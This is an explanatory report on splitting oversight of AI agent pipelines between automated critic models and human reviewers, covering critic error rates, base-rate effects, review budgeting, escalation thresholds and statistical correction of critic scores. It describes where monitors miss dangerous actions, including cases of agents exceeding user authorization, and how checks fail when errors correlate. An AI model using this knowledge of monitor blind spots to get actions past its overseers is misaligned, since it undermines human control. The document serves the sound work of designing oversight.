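# Dividing Oversight Between Automated Critics and Human Review in AI Pipelines

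## What the checks in an AI pipeline are and what they cost

An AI pipeline is a chain of steps in which AI models turn a request into finished work, such as a change to a program, a batch of analyses or a series of actions on a company's computers. At several places along the chain, a person or another model can check the work before it goes further. A critic is a model that examines another model's output or proposed action and flags, scores or blocks it. Researchers also call these models judges, verifiers or reviewer models. Dividing oversight means deciding which work gets which check and where people should spend their checking time.

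Human review time is short at software companies. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each human-submitted change grew by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,590 Microsoft developers in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week reviewing. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported no less difficulty than the others. That may only be because the most overloaded developers turn to AI, but it doesn't support the idea that adding a critic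 is enough.

### One task from specification to release

A coding agent is a model that can read a code repository, edit files and run commands. Suppose a company asks one to move its order records into a new database table. The task starts with a specification. The check at this point is whether the request is clear and is the right thing to do, since a mistake here carries into every later step.

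The agent then proposes a short plan for the user to review. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't cleanly measure how much attention users pay, because most commands are harmless and a user may reject a plan as a matter of taste.

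The agent then acts, often hundreds of times. Most actions can run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that confines the agent to certain files and usually cuts it off from the network, so a natural place for a check is the point where an action would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but a critic examined them instead and denied 7. In 4 of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in 3 it stopped and asked the user.

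When the agent has finished, automated tests, a critic and a colleague can check the whole change before it joins the shared code. At release, the last step, Meta sends new code to a small part of its systems first, and its engineers watch the logs and roll the change back if something breaks.

If the agent in the example plans to delete the old table as soon as it has copied the records, someone reading the plan can stop it with one sentence. If nobody catches the mistake in the plan, a critic can still block the delete command. If it is found only after release, when orders are missing, recovering them depends on having a backup.

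### Checks that hold an action and checks made afterwards

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, sorts checks on agents' plans into those made before, during and after execution. The most important distinction for dividing work between automated critics and human reviewers is whether the action has to wait for the check.

A check that holds an action can prevent harm, but work stops while it runs, so it must be fast. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a critic that judges shell commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run. Edits to files inside the project skip the critic, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the edits later. In general, checking afterwards works when somebody can undo the damage, but not when the agent has, for example, posted a password on a public site.

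Some arrangements fall in between. Meta's automated review system, RADAR, approves some machine-written changes but holds them for a set period during which a person can object. It also lets some human-written changes go in immediately and has a person review them afterward. Anthropic's code review product comments on a change but neither approves nor blocks it, according to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, so each team decides whether to wait for its comments.

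A denial need not stop the work either. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the denial and tries another approach. The system asks the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. This makes a false alarm much less disruptive, since it usually requires one retry and no human time.

### Error rates, and why most flags can be false

Anthropic tested the auto mode critic on 10,000 real actions by its own staff and, separately, on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The critic wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the dangerous ones. The table applies those rates to 100,000 actions, assuming that one in a thousand is dangerous. Anthropic gives no figure for how common dangerous actions are.

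| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Acceptable actions | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 483 | 99,517 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of bad cases that the check catches, here 83 of 100. The miss rate is the share it misses, 17%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that the check wrongly flags, here 400 of 99,900, or 0.4%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 83 of 483, coincidentally also 17%. About five in six flags are false, even though the critic rarely flags an acceptable action, because there are about a thousand times as many acceptable actions as bad ones.

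This is the base-rate effect. The same critic's precision would be 68% if one action in a hundred were dangerous and 2% if one in ten thousand were. A team that knows a critic's recall and false alarm rate therefore also needs an estimate of the base rate to predict how many of the critic's flags will be worth a person's time. The miss rate is also uncertain here. With only 52 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to about 30%.

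Auto mode's critic has two stages, which show the tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and flagging ordinary ones. A quick first stage, told to err toward blocking, misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions but flags 8.5% of the ordinary ones. A slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions. At five minutes per flag, people would need about 715 hours to review the first stage's flags for the 100,000 actions above. Reviewing only the flags that survive the second stage would take about 40 hours, but roughly ten more dangerous actions would get through.

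How much precision a critic needs depends on what its findings are worth. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, put the net value of a review comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment takes ten minutes to verify and a false one wastes another five. If missing a real bug would lose two hours, comments save as much time as they take when 12% of them are correct. If it would lose twenty minutes, 60% must be correct. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its reviewer to keep precision high, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. For the automated checks that score a model's code during training, the same team prefers higher recall at the expense of precision, because nobody has to read the false alarms.

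### Four uses of checking effort

The easiest critic to set up is a general one, a capable model that gets instructions but no special training for the task. It uses computation, adds some delay and raises false alarms. Anthropic's code reviewer runs several agents in parallel and then filters their findings. A review takes about 20 minutes on average, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and costs $15 to $25, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'*. General critics are suited to catching errors that are visible in the work itself, such as a slip in logic or an exposed password. How well they perform depends heavily on the material they get. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 found many serious problems when it had only the changed lines, but it also raised many false alarms. When it had access to the whole repository and could run code,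 it found more of them and raised fewer false alarms.

An in-distribution critic is trained on the same kinds of tasks and outputs that it will check in use, and somebody has to pay for the training and the labelled examples. At OpenAI, the reviewer with dedicated training made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than plain GPT-5. Meta's Diff Risk Score, a different sort of example, predicts which code changes will cause trouble in production. At one setting that Adams and colleagues mention, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that lead to incidents. Most flagged changes are still harmless if incidents are rare, but a reviewer who reads only the flagged changes finds incident-causing ones six times as often as one who reads at random. Such critics suit errors that recur and leave a record, and they are most likely to fail on errors with no precedent in the training data.

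Asynchronous updating means retraining the model or its critic on judgments that arrive after the outputs have been used. It takes expert time, and the system keeps producing faulty outputs until the update arrives. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model against a proxy reward, an automated score that stands in for an expert's judgment, and periodically updated the proxy with new expert comments. In one of their two settings, writing plans for research experiments, this matched training on the expert's scores with a tenth as many expert judgments. Their "expert" was a stronger AI model, so the saving in human hours is an inference. Deployed systems can collect such judgments from their users. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same OpenAI reviewer, proposes using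 developers' reactions to review comments as a further training signal. Updating suits errors that repeat and do little harm each time, but it comes too late for the case that prompted it. A later section discusses when that is acceptable.

The last use is human review at high-leverage points, where one error would affect many later outputs or nobody could reverse it. This check takes the most time and effort per case. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, relays a figure from Google that the average change takes about 60 minutes of its author's active time between going out for review and submission, not counting the reviewer's time. Verifying a critic's finding can also be slow. Trębacz recalls dismissing some of the reviewer's comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour of digging that they were right. Reviewing also tires people, and in Newman and colleagues' survey,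 56% found code review more draining than it used to be.

Human reviewers can add knowledge of what the work is for. A critic that reads only the code may be unable to tell, for example, that the team had agreed to keep the old table for another month. At Microsoft, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted toward design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

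### Oversight as a question of cost

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of judging whether an AI system's actions are good, even when the system is very capable. Discussions of it have often focused on actions that people could not understand at all, which explains the interest in methods such as debate, where models argue opposing sides before a weaker judge.

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that this misses the more central case, in which people could understand any particular action if they spent long enough on it, but the AI takes far too many actions for that. The aim of oversight research is then to get better judgments per hour of human time, or in Shlegeris's terms a better frontier between quality and cost. A project has to set a budget for checking each action, which determines how subtle a problem its reviewers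 can detect. Nobody would spend a project's entire resources on checking one action, so an action can be too subtle for the budget even when it is well within human understanding.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that no practical amount of effort would expose them. The argument is strongest for AI systems not much more capable than people, which Shlegeris expects to account for much of the risk. Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget does not buy enough judgments, and latency is too high when the judgments arrive too late. Adding a second reviewer may fix low throughput but do little to shorten an agent's wait for an answer.

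Theory can partly answer how best to spend a limited number of hours by working out what follows from stated assumptions. Anand and Singh (2026) analyse a model in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* in which even a perfect check on the work a step inherits leaves the errors that the step itself introduces. But they chose their error rates by hand and assumed that agents err independently, so their model cannot supply figures for a real pipeline. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) holds the review budget fixed and varies the rule that ranks the queue, so any difference in results is due to the rule, at least for the test items and mix of errors in that experiment.

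Records of deployed systems cover large amounts of real work but usually lack a fair comparison. At Meta, changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. However, RADAR is designed to select low-risk changes, and the record doesn't show how much of the difference comes from that selection.

Two checks may miss the same cases, so measuring their combined protection requires running both on the same bad cases and counting how many get past both. Anthropic published enough data to do this for one test, in which 1,053 paid testers each met a single dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and auto mode's critic blocked 937. The critic missed only 6 of the commands that the testers blocked, so 110 got past both.

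## Theory: how to divide a checking budget between models and people

A check is worth the loss it prevents. Suppose an output has probability *p* of being bad, a check catches a share *r* of bad outputs, and each bad output that gets through costs *L*. Running the check then prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. Dividing by the cost of the check, *c*, gives the loss prevented per dollar or per hour:

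*p* × *r* × *L* / *c*

With a limited budget, the best plan is to start with the check that prevents the most loss per dollar or hour, then move to the next best, until the money or time runs out. Suppose an hour spent reviewing database changes would prevent $300 of loss and an hour spent on documentation would prevent $80. Moving one hour from documentation to database changes would prevent another $220 of loss, so a plan that leaves such a gap can't be the best one. This marginal rule applies to both people and models.

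The *p* in the formula is the probability that the output is still bad after all the earlier checks, so a second check that catches only what the first one caught adds nothing. Catching an error prevents a loss only if someone can act on it, so *Risk Is Not Review Value* ranks cases by whether a reviewer could fix them as well as by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Which cases are worth a review

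If all the outputs look alike, the ratio is the same for each of them, so either every review is worth its cost or none is. With a loss of $500, a recall of 70% and a review cost of $5, reviews are worth their cost when more than 1.4% of outputs are bad. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, proved a similar result for factories. Under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect the whole batch or none of it. Reviewing only some outputs makes sense if the budget can't cover them all, if the reviews are meant to measure quality, or if something, such as a critic's flag or score, distinguishes the riskier outputs in advance.

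Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for single cases that allows for reviewers' own mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that a figure read from an invoice is correct, and *r_H* the probability that it is wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the figure costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *r_H* *L*. Review is therefore cheaper when

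*q* < 1 − *r_H* − *c*/*L*

If an error costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and 3% of figures are still wrong after review, people should review any figure that is less than 95% likely to be right. If an error costs only $100, the threshold drops to 77%. A figure that is 90% likely to be right should go to a person in the first case but not in the second, so using a single confidence threshold for every kind of output wastes effort.

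Lonkar's rule assumes that *r_H* is the same however good the original figure was, which implies that reviewers sometimes spoil correct figures. If reviewers instead catch 70% of errors and spoil nothing, reviewing a $1,000 figure is worth the money until confidence in it exceeds 97%. For outputs that are probably fine, whether to review them therefore depends on how often reviewers introduce errors, which few teams measure.

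When reviewers can't do every worthwhile review, the value of each review should be compared with that of the next-best review it displaces, rather than with the reviewer's wage. Lonkar handles this by capping the share of documents that can go to people and choosing the best threshold under the cap.

People can also review part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which aspects of a case a person should judge when an AI has already scored all of them. Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about an aspect is the product of how much human judgments vary in ways the AI's score doesn't predict and how strongly that leftover variation predicts the final outcome. A large gap between AI and human scores doesn't by itself make human review valuable. If the AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, subtracting two points from each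 score fixes the error, and nobody needs to reread the papers.

Tan and colleagues tried this on up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, each scored on ten aspects. Human judgments on three well-chosen aspects predicted the average reviewer score almost as well as judgments on all ten, with a mean error 0.013 points larger. Choosing the aspects where model and human disagreed most gave substantially worse predictions. However, a language model had extracted the human judgments from existing human-written reviews, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in practice.

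### Diminishing returns

The first check on an output usually removes more error than the fifth. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) measured the effect of adding review rounds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. With one critic and one round of review, the agent solved 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per attempt, including the agent's own costs. A second round raised this to 65.6% at $0.61, or about $4.80 for each additional task solved. Going from two rounds to four added only half a percentage point and cost $0.16 more per attempt, or about $32 for each additional task solved. If a solved task is worth $10, it makes sense to stop after two rounds.

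The marginal rule compares every way of spending the next dollar, including different arrangements of the same critics. Four critics reviewing at once reached 65.8% at $0.62, while four successive rounds reached 66.1% at $0.77. The simultaneous reviews did nearly as well because the agent revised its work once using all the feedback.

Diminishing returns also make the rule easy to compute. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) studies where to place a few expensive models that pull toward the truth in a network of cheap, unreliable agents, each of which moves toward the average of its neighbours' answers. The algorithm repeatedly buys the placement that reduces error most per dollar. Itkin proves that each expensive model removes less error than it would have if added earlier, so the algorithm, combined with an exhaustive search over the first three purchases, achieves at least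 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the error reduction of the best possible placement. The guarantee covers average error in this mathematical model and doesn't extend to the worst case.

The same analysis covers the choice between a few strong correctors and many medium ones. Spreading the money is best if correcting power rises more and more slowly with price, but one strong corrector is best if it rises steeply enough. Itkin measured Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found diminishing returns for checking facts and mathematics. Returns increased with size for tracing what a program does, so always buying more cheap critics would be risky for code.

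### Errors inherited along a chain

In a pipeline, each step works on what the previous step produced. Anand and Singh give a stepwise version of the marginal rule for this setting. Suppose the available checks are ordered from weakest to strongest and numbered by *v*. Moving from check *v* − 1 to the stronger check *v* pays if

κ_v − κ_{v−1} ≤ λ(1 − *g*)μ(ρ_v − ρ_{v−1})

Here κ_v is the cost of check *v* per item, and ρ_v is the share of bad inputs that it catches. λ is the loss from a bad item, μ is the probability that the item's input was already bad, and *g* is the probability that the step itself introduces an error. The left side is the extra cost, and the right side is the extra loss prevented. The factor 1 − *g* is there because catching a bad input prevents no loss if the step then introduces an error.

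For example, suppose a bad item costs $50, 10% of inputs are bad and the step fails 5% of the time. A check that catches 80% of bad inputs instead of 50% prevents about $1.43 more in expected losses per item (50 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30), so it is worth buying if it costs at most that much more. Comparing each check only with the next weaker one can go wrong when stronger checks bring increasing returns. A weak check may not be worth its price even though a much stronger one is, so a team should also compare each check with no check at all.

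The formula takes μ as given, but in a long chain μ depends on the checks at earlier steps. If *m* is the share of bad items after one step, the share after the next step is

*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*

The first term is the new errors, and the second is the inherited errors that escaped the check. Repeating the step brings the share ever closer to a fixed point, the value at which new errors exactly replace the ones that the checks remove:

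*m** = *g* / (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

The table gives the share of bad items when each step fails 5% of the time and the chain starts with clean inputs.

| Share of bad inputs caught at each step (ρ) | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.3% | 40.1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 11.7% | 19.5% | 20.8% |
| 0.8 | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Even a weak check stops errors from accumulating without limit. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the long-run share of bad items by more than two thirds, but a perfect check would remove only another 1.2 percentage points. Once ρ is 0.8, it is better to make the steps themselves more reliable, because halving *g* to 2.5% brings the share down to 3.1%.

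Anand and Singh warn against using the stepwise rule in such a chain without holding μ fixed, and the error from doing so can be large. In the example above, with a loss of $50 per bad item, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 at every step saves $7.33 per item in the long run. A team that already has the strong check would see that only 6.2% of inputs are bad, and if it put that figure into the stepwise rule, it would value the upgrade at $1.76. It might then drop the check without realizing that the check is the reason so few inputs are bad.

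### Escalating cases below a confidence threshold

A common way to combine models and people is to accept an output when the system's confidence is above a threshold and send it to a person otherwise. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, treat the choice of threshold as a problem of minimising cost. Let *k_m* be the machine cost per case, *k_h* the cost of a human review and *e* the share of cases escalated. The aim is to minimise

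*k_m* + *k_h* × *e*

subject to

(1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *a_h* ≥ *Y*

where *a* is the success rate among the cases accepted without review, *a_h* is the success rate among the reviewed ones, and *Y* is the reliability that the organisation requires. Both *a* and *e* depend on the threshold. If all reviews cost the same, the cheapest policy is the one that meets the target with the fewest escalations.

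Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agents auditing patient records, using each agent's stated confidence. They chose the thresholds on 375 cases, adding a five-point safety margin, and tested them on another 375. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With that margin, both would have needed review of nearly half the cases if their confidence scores had carried no information. By this estimate, using Sonnet 5's confidence scores saved about twice as much human work as using GPT-5.4's.

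The reviewers' 90% success rate was an assumption, and no threshold could bring the system's reliability above it. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of its cases. Chatrath and colleagues also report that reviewers must succeed at least 68% of the time for Sonnet 5's policy to pass, and at least 81% of the time for GPT-5.4's. A company can compare those figures with its own reviewers' success rate.

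A threshold that just meets the target on past cases may fail on new ones. The policy for another agent, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower confidence limit was 72.5%, so it did not qualify. Without the safety margin, only 46% of the policies across the range of targets would have qualified.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025), in *Trust or Escalate*, build the allowance for chance into the choice of threshold. Their critic compares two model answers, and the goal is that it agrees with the majority of human annotators at least, say, 90% of the time on the cases it decides. The procedure uses a few hundred cases that people have already judged, 500 in the main experiments:

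1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and take the cases where the critic's confidence is above it.
2. Count how often the critic disagrees with people on those cases, and compute an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution.
3. If the limit is below 10%, lower the threshold slightly and repeat. Stop when the limit first exceeds 10%, and keep the last threshold that passed.

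For instance, 12 disagreements in 200 cases is a rate of 6%, with a 90% upper limit of about 9%, so that threshold passes. At a lower threshold, 27 disagreements in 300 cases is a rate of 9%, but the upper limit is over 11%, so the procedure stops. In a test on summaries with a 90% target, choosing the threshold from the raw rate, with GPT-4-turbo as the critic, met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full procedure met it in 90.8%, in line with the 90% it was designed for.

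To achieve this, it decided only 55.7% of the cases. Jung and colleagues keep costs down by trying a small model first and passing a case to a larger one only if the small one isn't confident enough. In a pipeline, people would handle the cases that the largest model isn't confident enough to decide.

The guarantee requires that future cases come from the same population as the labelled ones and that disagreement generally rises as the threshold falls. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) points out that a confidence score that ranks cases badly can break the second condition. The guarantee covers agreement with people, so it does not protect against errors that the annotators share.

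### Spending 288 reviews on 10,000 outputs

Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. A critic flags 90% of the bad ones and 2% of the 9,900 good ones, so it flags 90 + 198 = 288 outputs in total. People have time to review 288 outputs. They catch 70% of the bad outputs they review, whether or not the critic flagged them. Assume for simplicity that they never reject a good one.

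| Plan | Bad outputs released | Good outputs blocked | Human reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The critic blocks everything it flags | 10 | 198 | 0 |
| People review the 288 flags and block those they confirm | 37 | 0 | 288 |
| People review a random 288 outputs, without a critic | 98 | 0 | 288 |
| The critic blocks everything it flags, and people review 288 outputs it passed | 9.8 | 198 | 288 |

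Random review is nearly useless for catching errors here. The sample contains about three bad outputs, and people catch two of them. Reviewing flagged outputs catches 31 times as many errors per review, because almost a third of them are bad.

But having people confirm the critic's flags lets through more bad outputs than using the critic alone. People correctly release the 198 false alarms, but they also release 27 of the 90 bad outputs that the critic caught. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, confirmation is better if releasing a bad output does less than 198/27, or about 7.3, times as much harm as blocking a good one. If an agent can try another approach when a critic blocks an action, false alarms do little harm and confirmation is probably a mistake. Confirmation makes more sense if a false alarm means rejecting a customer's legitimate claim.

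The value of reviewing a flag therefore depends on what would happen without the review. If the system releases flagged outputs by default, each review prevents about 0.22 bad outputs on average. If it blocks them by default, a review prevents no bad outputs and can only release good ones.

Reviewing outputs that the critic passed catches very little, because only 10 of those 9,712 are bad. The 288 reviews catch 0.2 of them on average and have an 81% chance of catching none. Such a sample is useful for measuring the critic's misses, which nobody would otherwise see. One batch gives only a rough measurement. If people find nothing wrong in 288 passed outputs, the 95% upper limit is still about 100 bad outputs among the 9,712 that people would recognise as bad. A team has to collect such samples over many batches to learn much about the miss rate.

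### Reviewing one specification that shapes every output

Now suppose that all 10,000 outputs follow one specification, which has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would make every output bad. A person who reviews the specification and catches such mistakes 70% of the time prevents 0.02 × 0.70 × 10,000 = 140 bad outputs on average. That is more than twice as many as all 288 reviews of flags prevent, even when the system would otherwise release the flagged outputs. If reviewing the specification takes a hundred times as long as reviewing one output, it still prevents about six times as many bad outputs per hour.

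This estimate is too high if someone would notice the problem early. If people would stop the pipeline after 500 bad outputs, the review prevents 7 bad outputs on average instead of 140. It would still take 32 reviews of flagged outputs to prevent that many. The critic may not help catch the problem, since a critic that judges outputs against a mistaken specification will pass outputs that follow it.

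The marginal rule can also assign too many reviewers to the same item if it treats their errors as independent. If each additional reviewer independently caught 70% of the remaining mistakes, the second would prevent 42 bad outputs on average, the third 13 and the sixth 0.34. With equal time per review, the rule would assign six people to the specification before anyone looked at a flag. But a fourth reviewer would probably miss a mistake that three competent reviewers had missed, for instance because none of the four knows what the customer wants.

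*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of agents that use one another's work. It gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since its agent was last audited, multiplied by one plus the number of later outputs that depend on it. An output with nine dependents from an agent last audited three rounds ago gets a weight of 30, while one with no dependents from an agent audited in the previous round gets a weight of 1. The system then places each audit where it most reduces the unchecked weight that later steps inherit. These weights measure how far an error would spread but not how likely or how harmful it would be, so a team would need to include both to calculate expected loss.

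### Blocking when either check objects, or only when both do

Suppose a second check examines all 10,000 outputs, catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. The system can block an output when either check flags it or only when both do. If the two checks err independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Recall | Bad outputs released | Good outputs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
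| Critic alone | 90% | 10 | 198 |
| Block if either objects | 97% | 3 | 295 |
| Block only if both object | 63% | 37 | 2 |

Under the first combined rule, a bad output gets through only if both checks miss it, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Under the second, the system blocks a bad output only if both checks catch it, with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. Ignoring the cost of the checks, requiring both objections is best if releasing a bad output is less than about 7 times as bad as blocking a good one. Blocking on either objection is best if it is more than about 14 times as bad, and using the critic alone is best in between.

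When the second check is a person, the two rules require very different amounts of human time. The person reviews only the 288 flagged outputs if blocking requires both objections, but must review the 9,712 outputs that the critic passed if either objection is enough. A shortage of reviewers therefore pushes teams toward requiring both, the rule with the lower recall. A second automated critic is often the only practical way to block on either objection.

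These results assume that the two checks make errors independently. If the second check misses all 10 of the bad outputs that the critic misses, blocking on either objection still releases those 10, and the second check adds only false alarms. Requiring both objections then gives a recall of 70%, somewhat better than the table suggests. But if the critic also raises all of the second check's false alarms, requiring both objections blocks 99 good outputs instead of 2.

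### Uncertain error rates and uneven reviewers

The models in this section rest on different assumptions, which the table compares.

| Model | Independence | Error rates | Reviewer quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise rule and fixed point (Anand and Singh) | A step's own failures are independent of missed bad inputs | Known | Each check's recall is constant while its tools work normally |
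| Escalation threshold (Chatrath and colleagues) | Test cases are independent of one another | Agents' rates estimated from labelled cases | Assumed to be 90% on every reviewed case |
| Calibrated threshold (Jung and colleagues) | Labelled and future cases are independent draws from one population | Estimated, with an allowance for chance | The majority human label counts as correct |
| The 10,000-output example | Critic and reviewers miss errors independently | Known | 70% on every output |

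The assumption that reviewer quality is constant is especially doubtful for escalated cases. Jung and colleagues found that an average of 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on cases their critics decided, but only 82% did on cases the critics declined to decide. An escalation threshold thus tends to send people the cases on which they are least reliable, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases will be too optimistic for escalated ones.

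Variation between reviewers also matters. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* distinguishes "predictable" inspectors, whose error rates are known and constant, from "erratic" ones, whose performance varies at random. In the chain above, a check that catches 50% of bad inputs at every step leaves 9.5% of items bad in the long run. If the check catches 20% of bad inputs in half the chains and 80% in the other half, average recall is the same but 13.5% of items end up bad. Rotating reviewers among the chains at random would bring the share of bad items back to 9.5%.

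A modest error in an assumed rate can leave too little human time to review every flag. If the critic in the 10,000-output example had a false alarm rate of 4% instead of 2%, it would raise 486 flags. With the 288 planned reviews, people would check only 59% of those flags and catch 37 bad outputs instead of 63.

Error rates can also change while the system is running. Anand and Singh consider a check that runs tests and uses few resources but becomes less reliable when the underlying tools degrade. The system can detect this degradation only through noisy signals. If the tools' condition affects only this check, the best policy is to use it until the probability that the tools are working properly falls below a threshold, and then switch. The best alternative may be a more robust check, but it may be no check if the robust one uses too many resources.

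Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, faced the problem of unknown rates at a Hewlett-Packard plant that tested circuit boards in several stages. They worked out which stages should test the boards and how strict each test should be to minimise the total cost of tests, repairs and defects that reached customers. Despite collecting a lot of data, they could not estimate the inputs well enough to compute the best policy. They applied a rougher version of the policy piece by piece, and their limited numerical results suggest that it easily outperformed the plant's previous practice.

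## Theory: how many human labels an automated critic needs

Human reviewers can spend their time catching bad outputs, as in the previous section, or measuring the critic. Without some measurement, a team can't tell how good its pipeline's output is or whether that quality is falling. Measurement requires calibration labels, which are human judgments used to estimate or correct the critic's errors. A critic that scores every output can reduce the number of labels needed, but usually by less than you might expect from its accuracy.

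### Why the raw pass rate is misleading

Suppose a critic has a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%, so it passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the pass rate of such a critic as

*q* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is the true share of good outputs, *s* is the share of good outputs that the critic passes and *α* is its miss rate.

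| True share of good outputs | Share the critic passes |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 84% |
| 95% | 92% |

The critic overstates quality by 13 points when quality is poor and understates it by about 3 points when quality is high. An improvement from 60% to 80% looks like a gain of only 11 points.

Because a critic's error depends on the system being judged, the critic can also rank systems in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove an extreme case. If a yes-or-no classifier judges classifiers that get right everything it gets right and more, it ranks them in exactly the reverse order, because every extra correct answer contradicts the judge. Even a critic that agrees with people 95% of the time can score a system up to 5 points too high or too low, so it is only certain to rank two systems correctly if they are more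 than 10 points apart.

According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat the critic's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes such as combining results from several prompts. Scoring more outputs only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), 95% confidence intervals computed from raw critic scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs.

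### Correcting the pass rate with a small labelled sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here, people label *n* outputs, and the critic scores those and *N* others from the same population. The estimate of the true share of good outputs is

*θ̂* = *f̄_N* − (*f̄_n* − *ȳ_n*)

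where *f̄_N* is the critic's average score on the unlabelled outputs, *f̄_n* is its average score on the labelled ones and *ȳ_n* is the average human label. The term in brackets estimates how far the critic overstates quality.

Suppose the critic above passes 86% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. People label another 400, chosen at random, and find 320 good and 80 bad. The critic passes 304 of the good ones and 32 of the bad ones, which is 336 in total, or 84% of the sample. Only 80% are good, so the critic overstates quality by 4 points. Subtracting this from 86% gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

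The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*σ*²_{f−y}/*n* + *σ*²_f/*N*)

where *σ*²_{f−y} is the variance of the difference between the critic's score and the human label, and *σ*²_f is the variance of the critic's scores. In the example these are 0.118 and 0.120, which gives a margin of 3.4 points. The 400 labels alone would give 80%, with a margin of 3.9 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the first term, so scoring another million outputs would barely help.

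This version gives the critic's scores full weight, so a poor critic can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes multiplying every critic score by an adjustable weight *λ*. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the critic is biased, and with a suitable *λ* its variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the labels alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which reduces the margin to 3.2 points. In practice the team also has to estimate the weight, which adds noise when there are few labels.

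The method makes no assumptions about how the critic works, but it requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the population that the estimate is about. The critic also can't have been trained on the same labels, so a team that retrains its critic needs to set some labels aside for measurement.

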